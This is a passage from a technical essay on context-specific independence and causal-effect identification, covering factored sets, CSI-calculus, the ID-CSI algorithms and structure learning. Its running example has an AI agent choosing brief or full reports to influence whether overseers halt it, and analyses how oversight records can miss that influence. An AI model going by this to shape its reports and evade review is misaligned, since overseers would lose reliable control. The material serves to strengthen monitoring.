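Garrabrant and colleagues' main result is that structural independence is sound and complete, meaning that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. They prove the same for individual events, so the result covers independence given "gate = open" or given D.

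The independence is structural if it holds after every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities, so we don't have to check every distribution. This suggests changing the probabilities to expose coincidences. In the version with the scan, sealing is equally common after either report, but if the share of faults rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the gate is sealed after 55% of brief reports (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) and still only 50% of full ones.

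For the variables in a causal graph, structural independence in the factored space built from that graph agrees exactly with d-separation. When some variables are functions of others, structural independence can represent patterns of independence that d-separation cannot. Suppose that the reviewer who uses the logs when a suspicion score is at least 10 occasionally picks the wrong source by mistake. Once we know whether the score is at least 10, the exact score gives no further information about which source the reviewer uses. Once we know the exact score, knowing whether it is at least 10 adds nothing either. The intersection rule would then imply that the source is independent of the score, which is false. D-separation satisfies the intersection rule in every graph, so no graph of these three variables can show exactly the right independences. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument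 with the mean of several variables. Structural independence does not always satisfy the rule, so it can represent both conditional independences without implying that the source is independent of the score.

The history also gives the correct result in the airlock example, where CSI-separation failed. There, X influences M only when S = 1, and M influences Y only when S = 0. If the modeller gives a single factor to each group of rows that share a distribution, changing X alone never changes Y. The factor for X is therefore not in the history of Y, and the two are orthogonal. This works because the history depends on the whole function from factors to Y, not on separate edges.

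This doesn't make the general problem easier. Each additional two-valued factor doubles the number of worlds, so the difficulty that Corander, Hyttinen and colleagues proved for labelled graphs reappears in finding the histories.

The theorem also requires a finite set of worlds. Garrabrant points out that if infinitely many coins are independent, "all tails" and "all heads" can't both have positive probability. The two events are therefore statistically independent in every such distribution, although both depend on every coin.

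### Objections and replies

People discussing Garrabrant's talk raised several difficulties, mostly with using the framework to infer structure from data. One concerns numerical coincidences. In the talk, Garrabrant concludes that X is before Y if X is independent of whether X and Y differ. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that this independence holds for any two yes-or-no variables that are each true exactly half the time. "Taller than the median" would therefore come both before and after "older than the median". Garrabrant replied that the framework, like Pearl's, is about probabilities in general position, meaning without coincidences, and that people should avoid probabilities of one half unless they have a specific reason to use them.

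Garrabrant has also proposed adding symmetries that swap factors or the parts of a factor, which could handle such cases, but doesn't expect the main theorem to carry over unchanged. The objection is serious for anyone who infers orthogonality from records, particularly those of engineered systems, where people often choose equal probabilities on purpose. It is much weaker when the modeller knows the mechanism and uses the definitions only to work out what follows from it.

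Another dispute is whether variables are more than the information they carry. Suppose Alice looks inside three envelopes, and Bob looks inside ten, including Alice's three. Alice's knowledge is before Bob's, whether she told him what she saw, he told her, or they never spoke. To cousin_it, this looked less like causation than like depending on fewer basic facts. Garrabrant partly agreed, and gave this as a reason for speaking of "time" instead of causality. Garrabrant sees a variable as nothing beyond its information content, so a variable and its perfect copy cannot have different places in time.

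An overseer may need to distinguish a variable from its copy. If the report the agent writes and the report that reaches the reviewer agree in every world, they are the same partition, and the model cannot represent tampering in between. Christiano notes in the discussion that if Alice could misread an envelope in even one possible world, what she perceives is a different variable from what the envelopes contain. This suggests that the modeller can represent tampering by adding a factor for whether the report arrives intact.

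The hardest question is where the factors come from. Even a set of four worlds has three factorizations into two factors, because "do the coins match?" can replace either coin. A simulation of the Game of Life, in which simple rules update a grid of cells, has what Garrabrant called "an obnoxious number" of factorizations, each with its own version of "before". When Filan asked how to find the right one, Garrabrant said that, much as in Pearl's approach, you repeat a trial many times, treat the independences in the data as orthogonalities, and check whether they contradict each other.

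The factors need not be visible in the data. A set of seven worlds can't be factored into two or more factors, because the number of worlds is the product of the numbers of parts in each factor, and seven is prime. But several worlds can look the same to an observer, as Garrabrant explained in reply to a commenter, michaelcohen. Suppose someone tosses a coin, then rolls a six-sided die after heads or a ten-sided die after tails. There are 16 observable outcomes, but a natural factored set has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 worlds, because each world also specifies what the die that wasn't rolled would have shown.

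Observations may not be enough to settle those extra details. With the leniency factor, the report decides the outcome on 3.2% of runs. If the reviewer's response to a brief report with an open gate came from a separate random draw, every halt rate would stay the same, but the report would decide the outcome on about 4.9% of runs.

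## Computing an action's effect from observational data

An overseer can sometimes use records of past reviews to compute how often reviewers would halt if the agent always wrote a brief report, written P(halt | do(A = brief)). The overseer may want this number without running the experiment, because the experiment would let an agent withhold information from the people who check it. The records can't show how a particular reviewer would have reacted to a different report.

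An effect is identifiable if the observed distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. One can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two models that fit the assumptions and produce the same observed distribution but have different effects. Hyttinen and Viinikka (2020), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Effects*, give an example. In one model, a coin toss determines X, and Y copies X. In the other, a hidden coin toss determines both. In both models, X and Y always agree, and each value occurs half the time. But setting X to 1 guarantees that Y = 1 in the first model and leaves the probability of Y = 1 at one half in the second. More records would not help tell the models apart, because both produce the same distribution of records.

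### Why do-calculus misses some effects

The standard tool for finding effects is do-calculus, Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. The rules let an analyst add or drop an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, and add or drop an intervention. Each rule applies only if a certain d-separation holds in the graph after some arrows are removed. If the rules and ordinary probability lead to an expression without the do-operator, that expression is a formula for the effect.

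Do-calculus is complete for plain graphs. Whenever its rules can't produce a formula for an action's effect, there are two models that fit the graph and the data but give different values for the effect, as Hyttinen and Viinikka's do.

This guarantee fails once we know some CSIs, because the two models only have to fit the graph. If we also know that the report makes no difference behind a sealed gate, we can discard any model in which it does, and the remaining models may all give the same effect. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) generalizes this. If we group the models that fit the graph by their observed distribution, an effect is identifiable when all the models within each group give it the same value. Extra knowledge only removes models, so it can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable but not the reverse. Any formula that do-calculus finds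 is therefore still correct, but its failure to find one no longer proves that none exists.

### Records that reverse the sign

Suppose the system behind a sealed gate logs its error messages and also shows them to the agent, so the agent can often tell that something has gone wrong. In past runs with a sealed gate, the agent wrote a brief report 80% of the time when there was a fault and 30% of the time when there wasn't. With an open gate, it saw no error messages and tossed a coin to decide whether to write a brief report. The records include the gate's state, the report and the outcome, but not whether there was a fault.

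The graph now has two more arrows than the original, F → A and G → A. We know two things that the graph doesn't show:

- F → A is vacuous when the gate is open, since the agent then has no clue about the fault.
- A → O is vacuous when the gate is sealed, since the reviewer then reads the logs.

The review table is the same as before, so the records look like this (the last column is for our information only):

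| Gate | Report | Share of runs | P(halt) | P(fault), unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sealed | brief | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| sealed | full | 0.48 | 0.153 | 0.067 |
| open | brief | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| open | full | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

An analyst might adjust for the gate by comparing brief and full reports at each gate position and averaging the results, weighted by how common each position is. This gives a halt probability of 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.356 for brief reports, and 0.8 × 0.153 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.175 for full ones. Brief reports would seem to double the chance of a halt. An overseer who believed this would conclude that an agent trying to avoid a halt has reason to write full reports.

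Brief reports actually lower the chance of a halt from 0.26 to 0.228, as in the original example, because the reviewer's behaviour and the frequency of faults haven't changed. The adjustment is wrong in the sealed runs, where brief reports are a sign of a fault and the reviewer finds the fault in the logs.

Do-calculus gives no formula for this effect. The path A ← F → O runs through an unrecorded variable, so adjusting for recorded variables can't block it. But the graph, with its two vacuous edges, has the same structure as the leading example in Tikka and colleagues, who show that the effect is identifiable.

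### Interventions as contexts

Tikka and colleagues first represent an intervention as a context. For each variable X, they add a switch with an arrow into X. When the switch is 0, X depends on its usual causes. When it is 1, something outside the model sets X, and every other arrow into X is vacuous. Labelled graphs can already represent arrows that carry no dependence in certain contexts, so they can also represent interventions.

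In the review example, let I be the switch for the report. The label on F → A becomes "gate open, or I = 1", and G → A gets the label "I = 1". The quantity we want, P(O | do(A)), then equals the ordinary conditional probability P(O | A, I = 1).

What remains is to get from probabilities in the records, where I = 0, to a probability with I = 1. Tikka and colleagues' CSI-calculus has eight rules for this. In the table, every expression may also include a shared context, and Z is a two-valued variable in rules 5 to 8:

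| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| 1 | replace P(Y given Z) with P(Y), or the reverse, if Y and Z are independent in the shared context |
| 2 | obtain P(Y) by summing P(Y, Z) over the values of Z |
| 3 | obtain P(Y given Z) by dividing P(Y, Z) by its sum over the values of Y |
| 4 | obtain P(Y, Z) by multiplying P(Y given Z) by P(Z) |
| 5 | obtain P(Y, Z = 0) by subtracting P(Y, Z = 1) from P(Y) |
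| 6 | obtain P(Y, Z) for all values of Z from the separate cases Z = 0 and Z = 1 |
| 7 and 8 | obtain one case from an expression that covers all values of Z, whichever side of the bar Z is on |

Only rule 1 uses the causal structure. The other rules apply ordinary probability or convert between general statements and particular cases. With the switches in place, rule 1 covers all three rules of do-calculus, so CSI-calculus can derive every formula that do-calculus can.

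### Deriving the formula

We can now derive the effect of the report in five steps.

1. Split by gate. P(O | A, I = 1) is the average of P(O | A, G = open, I = 1) and P(O | A, G = sealed, I = 1), weighted by the probability of each gate position given A and I = 1.

2. Simplify the weights. When I = 1, no arrow runs from the gate or the fault to the report, so the report carries no information about the gate. If we then disregard the report, neither does the switch. The weights are therefore P(G = open) = 0.2 and P(G = sealed) = 0.8.

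3. Simplify the open case. With an open gate, F → A is vacuous. Once we know the report and the gate, no open path leads from the switch to the outcome, so it doesn't matter whether the agent chose the report or someone else did. Hence P(O | A, G = open, I = 1) = P(O | A, G = open), which is in the records.

4. Simplify the sealed case. With a sealed gate and I = 1, every arrow that touches the report is vacuous, apart from the one from the switch. We can therefore drop the report, which leaves P(O | G = sealed, I = 1). The switch could affect the outcome only through the report, and A → O is vacuous, so we can drop the switch too. This leaves P(O | G = sealed), which is also in the records.

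5. Combine the cases:

P(O | do(A)) = P(O | A, G = open) × P(G = open) + P(O | G = sealed) × P(G = sealed)

This is Tikka and colleagues' Equation 1 with our variables. In step 4, we have to remove the report from the expression before we drop the switch. The report is a collider on the path I → A ← F → O, so observing it makes the switch informative about the fault, and the test for dropping the switch would fail while the report is still there.

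In the records, reviewers halted on 26% of all sealed runs, so the formula gives

- brief report: 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.228
- full report: 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.26

The formula differs from the ordinary adjustment only in that it pools the sealed runs instead of comparing brief and full reports among them. We know the report has no effect in sealed runs, so any difference in outcomes between brief and full reports there must come from something else.

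The formula depends on both labels being right, and these records can't confirm either, because both describe a graph that includes an unrecorded fault. Suppose the agent had also seen the error messages when the gate was open, and had written brief reports at the same rates of 80% and 30%. With the gate open, reviewers would then have halted after 15% of brief reports and 15.3% of full ones. The true effect would still be 0.032, but the formula would give 0.238 and 0.239, an effect of less than 0.001, and an analyst with this one wrong label would conclude that brief reports are harmless.

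CSIs can also let us compute an effect when the data lack some kinds of runs. The old version of the agent described in the opening section wrote a brief report exactly when the gate was open. Its records contain no brief reports with a sealed gate, so adjusting for the gate is impossible. But the formula for a brief report uses only two halt rates, the rate for brief reports with an open gate (0.10) and the overall rate with a sealed gate (0.26), and it gives the correct value of 0.228.

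For a full report, the formula needs the halt rate for full reports with an open gate, which the old agent never produced. Here we can use the other independence from the review table: after a full report, the gate makes no difference. The missing rate is therefore the same as with a sealed gate, 0.26. The two independences turn a misleading gap of 0.16 into the true effect of 0.032. (Tikka and colleagues assume that every combination of values has positive probability, so their theorems don't cover these records. The argument still works if the labels describe how reviewers would respond, and not only what happened in the runs we have.)

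### Searching for a formula

The derivation was short because the example has one gate. Applying the rules by hand to a larger graph is impractical because there are many contexts and many expressions that might be useful. Tikka and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an effect is non-identifiable is NP-hard when the input is a labelled graph, although it takes polynomial time without labels. Their hardness proof encodes logical formulas in the labels, much like the earlier one for independences.

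They therefore use a search, which runs forward from the observed distribution:

1. Among the expressions found so far, pick the one that most resembles the target, according to a heuristic score.
2. Apply every rule to it. Rules 4 to 6 need a second expression, which the search must already have found. Rule 1 needs an independence, which the search tests using the labels, CSI-separation and then division into cases, as described earlier.
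3. Keep each new expression, and stop if one is the target. The steps that led to it give the formula.
4. If there is nothing left to expand, report that the search has found no formula.

The search also has to keep the less promising expressions. Tikka and colleagues found that following only the expression closest to the target would miss several identifiable effects, because the formulas for those effects have such indirect derivations.

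The search was tested on random graphs with seven to nine variables, two of them hidden, with a limit of 30 minutes per graph. It was considerably faster when one expression could cover several contexts than when each expression had to fix the value of every variable. It spent most of its time checking independences for rule 1 and finding pairs of expressions to multiply under rule 4.

The formulas it finds are sometimes surprisingly simple. In one example, a recorded variable W removes the hidden influence on X whenever W = 1, and the effect of X on Y is P(Y | X, W = 1). Here W acts as the intervention switch. The review example would be similar if a script had chosen the type of report on some past runs without regard to faults. An analyst could then compute the effect from those runs alone, provided that whatever triggered the script had no other connection to the outcome.

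Another example needs a different method in each context. When a switch A is 1, it is enough to adjust for a variable W. When A is 0, a hidden common cause still connects X and Y, but the whole effect passes through an intermediate variable Z. The search then uses the front-door formula, which combines the effect of X on Z with the effect of Z on Y. The overall effect is the average of the two results, weighted by how often A takes each value. Do-calculus on the unlabelled graph finds no formula for this effect.

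### When every context has an answer

Theorem 6 of Tikka and colleagues shows that a simpler method suggested by these successes doesn't work in general. The method deletes the vacuous edges for each context, runs the fast standard algorithm on each graph, and averages the results. An effect may be unidentifiable overall even if it is identifiable in the context-specific graph for every value of some set of variables. This holds even when the variables are observed and the effect in each graph is the effect given that context.

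One obstacle is that the action may change how often each context occurs. Suppose reviewers halt 30% of the time with a sealed gate and 10% of the time with an open one, whatever the report says. The records show that the gate was sealed after 90% of brief reports and 10% of full ones, and that the two reports were equally common. An unrecorded alarm may have influenced both the report and the gate. Consider two models:

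- The agent chose its reports by tossing a coin, and the report caused the gate to be sealed or open. If the agent always wrote brief reports, reviewers would halt with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28.
- The alarm went off half the time. The agent wrote a brief report exactly when it did, and the gate was sealed on 90% of runs with an alarm and 10% of runs without. The report had no effect on the gate. If the agent always wrote brief reports, the gate would still be sealed half the time, and reviewers would halt with probability 0.20.

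Both models match the records. We know that the report has no effect within each context. But to average over the contexts, we also need to know how often the gate would be sealed after the intervention, and the records don't determine that.

An obstacle can also arise within a single context. In the earlier example of a misleading context-induced graph, from Chen and Darwiche's later paper, the front-door formula seems to apply. The example's two models agree on every observed probability, but under the intervention one gives the outcome a probability of about 0.54 and the other about 0.59. The front-door formula gives 0.56, which is wrong for both.

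### Contexts that nothing in the model influences

Working graph by graph does succeed when the labels' contexts involve only control variables, which here means observed variables without parents. *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* (Mokhtarian, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in this setting, an effect is identifiable from the labelled graph if and only if it is identifiable in the graph for every combination of the control variables' values. Each of these graphs omits the control variables and any edges that are vacuous in that context.

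If the effect is identifiable in every graph, we can combine the results because the context variables, such as the gate, have no parents. Nothing else in the model determines whether the gate is sealed, so runs in which it happens to be sealed are the same as runs in which someone has sealed it, and no action can change how often it is sealed. The overall effect is therefore the average of the effects in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs in the records.

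Conversely, if the effect is not identifiable in the graph for one context, then two models of that context produce the same data but different effects. Mokhtarian and colleagues extend each to a model of the whole system in which that context occurs on all but a tiny fraction ε of runs. The observed distributions of the extended models differ by at most ε, but their effects still differ by nearly the original amount. No continuous formula could give such different answers from almost identical data, however small ε is. The definition of identifiability that Mokhtarian and colleagues use requires a continuous formula, so the overall effect isn't identifiable.

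The resulting algorithm first fills in any implied labels and removes edges that never matter. It then runs a standard identification algorithm on each graph and adds up the weighted results. In the version of the review example with error messages, the gate has no parents, so the algorithm applies:

- With an open gate, only A → O connects the report with the outcome, so the effect is P(O | A, G = open).
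- With a sealed gate, the only connection is A ← F → O. The report has no effect, and the answer is P(O | G = sealed).

Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives the formula we derived above. Mokhtarian and colleagues make the same comparison using Tikka and colleagues' leading example. There, solving two small problems replaces a chain of seven rule applications that a search must find in the right order.

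Their algorithm took around 0.02 seconds on graphs with 100 variables. On graphs with only 10, they report, the search of Tikka and colleagues sometimes needed 30 minutes. The speed depends on having few control variables, because the number of graphs grows exponentially with them. (In the experiments, they merged all the control variables into one.)

The condition about parents matters most to an overseer. The algorithm applies if a random draw or a fixed schedule decides whether the gate is sealed, but not if the gate responds to the report, as with the automatic scan, or to anything else in the model. An overseer who wants to measure an agent's influence from ordinary records therefore has a reason to choose at random which reviews use the logs, and to record the result.

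### One action and one outcome

So far, an effect has counted as identifiable only if the data determine it for every action and every outcome. An overseer may need it for only some of them. For example, someone deciding whether to require full reports wants to compare P(halt | do(A = full)) with the current rate of halts, but doesn't need P(halt | do(A = brief)). Chen and Darwiche give the example of a district with speed limits on some of its streets. Before extending the limits to every street, officials want to know the accident rate that would result, but they don't need to know the rate with no limits at all.

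Chen and Darwiche call an effect state-based if it concerns a particular value of the action and a particular value of the outcome, and variable-based if it covers all values of both. A graph alone does not distinguish between the values of a variable, so if one state-based effect is identifiable from it, they all are. CSIs apply to particular values, so when they are known, a state-based effect can be identifiable even if the variable-based effect is not.

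For a simple case without the gate, suppose that on busy days the agent is more likely to write a brief report and reviewers are hastier, but the records don't show which days were busy. Reviewers must work through a fixed checklist whenever the report is full, so a busy day doesn't affect the chance of a halt after a full report. P(halt | do(A = full)) is therefore the rate of halts after full reports in the records. P(halt | do(A = brief)) isn't identifiable, because brief reports were more common on busy days and we can't separate the effect of a brief report from the effect of a busy day.

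In Chen and Darwiche's salary example, an employee's age affects their years of experience. Age and degree affect their job level, and salary depends on degree, experience and job level. The data don't include age or degree. The company ignores degrees when it sets the salaries of entry-level employees. Consider the probability that an employee would be entry-level with a low salary if they had at least ten years of experience. Experience doesn't affect job level in this graph, and degree doesn't affect an entry-level salary, so the answer is

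P(job = entry-level) × P(salary = low | experience ≥ 10, job = entry-level)

and both factors are in the data. The corresponding probability for a senior employee is not identifiable. A senior salary depends on degree, and among senior employees, experience carries information about degree, because it is a clue to age, and age and degree both help to determine who becomes senior.

CSIs can also help compute the variable-based effect. In a second version of the example, experience has no direct effect on salary, and the company ignores degrees when it sets the job level of anyone with at least ten years of experience. Degree and job level are therefore unrelated among these employees, so the effect of job level on salary for all employees is P(salary | job, experience ≥ 10). The example above used W = 1 in much the same way.

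### Knowing all the values a variable can take

A label covers only the values that it mentions. In the first of Chen and Darwiche's examples about flight delays, the country of departure is hidden and may influence both a treatment X and the delay Y. The country doesn't influence X for short flights or Y for long ones. The effect of X on Y is identifiable if every flight is either short or long, but not if there could be a third kind, because the country might influence both X and Y on those flights.

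Chen and Darwiche call knowledge of a variable's possible values a state constraint. On its own, such a constraint doesn't make any more effects identifiable, at least in graphs where each hidden variable has no parents and exactly two children. It helps only in combination with CSIs.

The formula for the flight example is the ordinary adjustment for flight length. The same kind of adjustment gave the wrong sign in the review example because a different edge is vacuous there. For long flights, the hidden variable has no influence on the outcome, so comparing values of X is safe. In the review example, the vacuous edge behind a sealed gate is the one from the report, and the fault still influences the outcome.

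The review formula also assumes that the gate has only two positions. If the gate were jammed on 1% of runs and we knew nothing about the report's effect there, the effect would no longer be identifiable. But we would still know the probability of a halt to within 0.01, because those runs can add at most 0.01 to it. A range that narrow is often enough for an overseer, even though the effect counts as unidentifiable.

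A second flight example shows all of this at once. An airline's being low-cost or high-cost can affect delays only through an intermediate variable, and three hidden variables connect the rest of the graph. The intermediate variable makes no difference to delays when it snows. One hidden influence on delays disappears when it rains, and another hidden influence, on the intermediate variable, disappears for low-cost airlines. If rain and snow are the only kinds of weather, the probability of a delay with a low-cost airline is

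P(raining) × P(delay | low-cost, raining) + P(snowing) × P(delay | snowing)

This has the same form as the review formula, with snow in place of the sealed gate. The effect isn't identifiable for high-cost airlines because the second hidden influence remains. Without the restriction on the weather, neither effect is identifiable.

### The ID-CSI algorithm

Chen and Darwiche's algorithm, ID-CSI, builds on the standard approach of dividing the graph into groups of variables that hidden causes tie together, called c-components. An effect can be written as a sum of products with one factor per component, so the algorithm can look for each factor separately. Given a treatment value and an outcome value, it works as follows:

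1. Take a context-induced graph (defined earlier) for those two values.
2. Remove the treatment, and keep only the outcome and the variables that can influence it.
3. Divide what remains into c-components.
4. For each component, look for a context in which the data determine its factor. In the graph for that context, the component's variables must have the same parents as in step 1. The context must not fix the value of any of those variables or parents, except at the treatment and outcome values in question.
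5. If every factor is available, combine them into a formula. Otherwise, try another context-induced graph, and report failure when there are none left.

Step 4 guards against the mistake with the front-door formula because the algorithm checks each factor against a context that the observed data can represent.

A second algorithm, ID-CSI-STATE, uses state constraints by dividing the possibilities into non-overlapping contexts that cover every case, such as "gate = open" and "gate = sealed". It runs ID-CSI on each context and adds the results. Both algorithms require the contexts in the labels to be observed. Mokhtarian and colleagues also require them to have no parents, while Tikka and colleagues allow them to be hidden. Unlike Tikka and colleagues' search, both algorithms can handle variables with more than two values.

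The practical versions of both algorithms use heuristics to choose one option at each step instead of trying them all. Chen and Darwiche tested these on 200 random graphs for each setting, with between 6 and 50 variables. They gave each arrow a CSI with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The table shows how many of the 200 effects the algorithms identified in graphs with 50 variables:

| Probability of a CSI | Graph only | CSIs, variable-based | CSIs, state-based | CSIs and known values, variable-based | CSIs and known values, state-based |
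|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 19 | 31 | 19 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 20 | 37 | 25 | 41 |

With known values, the gap between the two levels grows from 4 effects to 16 as CSIs become more common. Asking about one action and one outcome helps more than knowing the values does. Even in the most favourable setting, about four in five effects remain unidentified. These results come from random graphs with many treatments and outcomes at once, so the proportions are a poor guide to a review system in which engineers placed the gates on purpose.

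The heuristics make the new algorithm miss few identifiable effects on small graphs, where it can be compared with Tikka and colleagues' search. With 6 variables and the most CSIs, the new algorithm identified 175 variable-based effects and the search identified 174. With 12 variables, the search finished only 127 of the 200 runs within five minutes and identified 79 effects. The new algorithm finished all 200, taking about a hundredth of a second each, and identified 121.

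### When a failed search is conclusive

All of these methods are sound, so a formula that one of them finds is correct if the graph and the labels are. They differ in what follows when they find nothing:

| Method | Contexts it can use | If it finds no formula |
|---|---|---|
| Do-calculus | none | the effect is not identifiable from the graph alone |
| CSI-calculus search | any, including hidden ones | undecided, unless there are no labels |
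| Algorithm for control variables | observed variables without parents | the effect is not identifiable |
| ID-CSI | observed variables | undecided, unless there are no labels |
| ID-CSI-STATE | observed variables with known values | undecided |

In 2020, Hyttinen and Viinikka listed completeness with CSIs as future work, and the algorithm for control variables settles the question only for its own class of contexts. In other contexts, an analyst who wants to be sure that an effect can't be computed has to construct two models that match the data and the labels but give different values for the effect.

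Chen and Darwiche (2024) give an exact criterion for when the effect is identifiable. They write the effect as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications whose inputs are the entries of the model's probability tables. Context-specific independences make some inputs equal, which simplifies the circuit. The effect is identifiable if and only if some circuit for it has a set of nodes that cuts every route from the inputs to the result, and every node in the set can be replaced by an expression in observed probabilities. They have no procedure that is guaranteed to find such a circuit and set.

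Non-identifiability is also a claim about all the distributions that the assumptions permit, not about one set of records. The same paper contains a graph in which the effect of X on Y is not identifiable in general, but some observed distributions determine it. The proof uses a distribution in which Y is independent of one variable when A takes one value and of another variable when A takes the other. All the variables involved are observed, so an analyst could find both independences in the data without knowing about them beforehand.

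## Learning from data which independences hold in which context

The formula in the last section relied on two known facts about the review system: the agent has no information about the fault when the gate is open, and reviewers ignore the report when it is sealed. An overseer who takes over an undocumented system has to learn such facts from its records. No amount of data can settle some of them, and learning others takes far more reviews than most systems will log.

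### What unlimited records can settle

Two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same skeleton (the edges without their directions) and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables with no edge between them. Such DAGs are equivalent, and we can't distinguish them using observational data.

Two labelled graphs are equivalent exactly when their context-specific graphs are equivalent in every context. Duarte and Solus prove a similar result for CStrees. To be equivalent, two CStrees must have the same minimal contexts, and their graphs in each of those contexts must have the same skeleton and v-structures.

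Checking more contexts gives more chances to find a v-structure, and so to learn an arrow's direction. In the version of the review example where the agent sees error messages when the gate is sealed, suppose a later audit has added the fault to the records. The records don't show whether the agent wrote its report before or after the reviewer decided, so we can't use timing to tell whether the report influenced the outcome or the outcome influenced the report.

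Ordinary independences can't determine the direction of the arrow between the report and the outcome. The only one among the four variables is between the fault and the gate, and reversing A → O changes neither the skeleton nor the v-structures. But when the gate is open, the fault and the report are independent, although each is related to the outcome. If the outcome influenced the report, the fault would be related to the report through the outcome. So, barring an exact cancellation, the arrow runs from the report to the outcome. The graph for an open gate contains the v-structure F → O ← A, which isn't a v-structure in the full graph because F → A is there too.

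Even so, the data do not determine the direction of some arrows. In the airlock example, X influences M only when S = 1, and M influences Y only when S = 0. Hyttinen and colleagues show that a labelled graph with an arrow from Y to M instead is equivalent. The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning DAGs from independence tests, would still point both arrows into M, because X and Y are independent and both linked to M. This is wrong if M influences Y.

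Duarte and Solus found context-specific v-structures in data on six risk factors for heart disease in 1,814 men. Among men whose work was mentally strenuous, blood pressure was independent of physically strenuous work, and both predicted smoking. This fixes an arrow from blood pressure to smoking in the learned model, but it is hard to believe that blood pressure affects smoking. An unrecorded common cause, such as age, could produce the same pattern. Most of the methods below assume there are no such causes.

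### Experiments in a single context

An experiment can settle directions that records leave open, and it need not cover every context. Duarte and Solus model interventions that change a variable's probabilities in some contexts and leave everything else alone. They add a node for the intervention, with arrows to the variables it targets, and then compare skeletons and v-structures as before. (Within a context, the intervention must target a variable's whole probability table, not selected rows.)

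Suppose tasks are either routine or critical, and overseers are willing to experiment only on routine ones. On those tasks, they give reviewers a guideline that makes them halt more often. If halts influenced reports, the mix of full and brief reports would change too. If the mix stays the same, the report comes before the halt in the causal order on routine tasks.

In one of Duarte and Solus's examples, an intervention in one context also determines an arrow's direction in another context, where no intervention took place. This works because a CStree puts the variables in the same order in all contexts. In a real system, the order may vary. If, on critical tasks, the agent wrote its reports after hearing the decision, carrying over the direction learned from routine tasks would give the wrong answer.

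### Learning a labelled graph by testing independences

Hyttinen and colleagues adapt the PC algorithm to labelled graphs. Their version, LPC, works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. For each connected pair, take a set of neighbouring variables and test whether the pair is independent for each assignment of values to that set. Start with the empty set and move on to larger ones. Record every context in which the pair is independent, but delete the edge only if the independence holds for all the values of some set.
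3. Look for three variables X, Y and Z such that, in some context, X and Z are independent while both remain linked to Y. If the context that separates X and Z doesn't include Y, point both edges at Y.
4. If that context does include Y, record that the two arrows don't meet there. Use these records and four further rules to orient more edges.
5. Label each remaining edge with the contexts recorded for it.

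In the example above, step 2 deletes the edge between the fault and the gate. It keeps the edges between the fault and the report and between the report and the outcome, but records "gate = open" for the first and the contexts with a sealed gate for the second. Step 3 then finds the v-structure for an open gate and orients A → O.

The method assumes that variables are dependent whenever some complete context leaves a path between them open. This rules out exact cancellations, such as the earlier case in which selection hid the report's effect. Hyttinen and colleagues found no violations of this assumption in simulations with random probabilities, but engineers often set probabilities equal on purpose in the systems they build.

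They tested LPC on 300 random graphs with ten variables, giving it the true distribution so that no test could go wrong. With the most labels, the graphs had 3,276 edges in total:

| Method | Edges oriented correctly | Edges reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 2,243 | 103 |
| conservative PC, which skips doubtful cases | 2,285 | 0 |
| LPC | 2,319 | 0 |

LPC oriented only 34 more edges than the conservative version of PC. Its advantage was larger over plain PC, which reversed about 3% of the edges. Hyttinen and colleagues warn that LPC can be far from accurate on real samples, where some test results are wrong, and recommend a different approach for such samples.

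### Scoring whole models

The alternative is to give each candidate model a score and search for the best one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = log-likelihood − (d/2) × log N

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits N records, and d is the number of free parameters. A model that gives two contexts separate probabilities fits at least as well as one that merges them, but it incurs a larger penalty for its extra parameter.

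The difficulty is the number of candidates. Duarte and Solus give these counts for two-valued variables:

| Variables | DAGs | CStrees | Staged trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 543 | 59,136 | 2,980,800 |
| 5 | 29,281 | about 26 billion | about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

Hyttinen and colleagues search labelled graphs exactly, but allow each variable at most four parents. Calculating the scores for 1,000 samples from a standard 37-variable test network took seven hours. The learned graph contained most of the correct edges.

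With only 100 or 200 samples, plain BIC overfitted badly. The learned graphs contained edges that their labels switched off in all but a few very rare contexts. One remedy is to accept an extra parent only if it improves the score by a clear margin. This made predictions more accurate, but an overseer should be wary of it. If an agent can influence its review only when a safeguard fails, that influence is represented by this kind of edge, which the remedy tends to delete.

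For staged trees, *Context-Specific Causal Discovery for Categorical Data Using Staged Trees* compares two ways to learn the colours when the order of the variables is fixed. Backward hill-climbing starts by giving every node its own colour, then repeatedly merges colours, each time choosing the merger that most improves the score. The other method clusters the nodes' estimated probabilities into a preset number of groups. An outer search finds the best order.

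The simulations used three to six binary variables and 100 to 10,000 records. Both methods recovered the causal order and the effects of interventions better than two algorithms for learning DAGs, although the data came from staged trees, which gave both methods an advantage. Clustering worked very well when the preset number of groups was right, but predicted the effects of interventions less accurately when that number was too low. Hill-climbing needed more data but worked with more complex trees.

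To test how much data is needed, Duarte and Solus generated samples from random CStrees with six binary variables and gave the learner the correct variable order. For trees with at most a third of the possible stages, the learned tree was close to the true one with 10,000 samples, and 100,000 were enough to recover almost all the trees exactly.

Larger systems need further restrictions. Strong and Smith (2022), in *Scalable Model Selection for Staged Trees*, order the nodes by their estimated probabilities before grouping them, so that computing time grows only quadratically. Rios, Markham and Solus (2024), in *Scalable Structure Learning for Sparse Context-Specific Causal Systems*, handle hundreds of variables in three stages:

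1. Ordinary independence tests narrow down each variable's possible parents.
2. A random search looks for a good order.
3. An exact search finds the best CStree for that order, among those whose contexts fix only a few variables.

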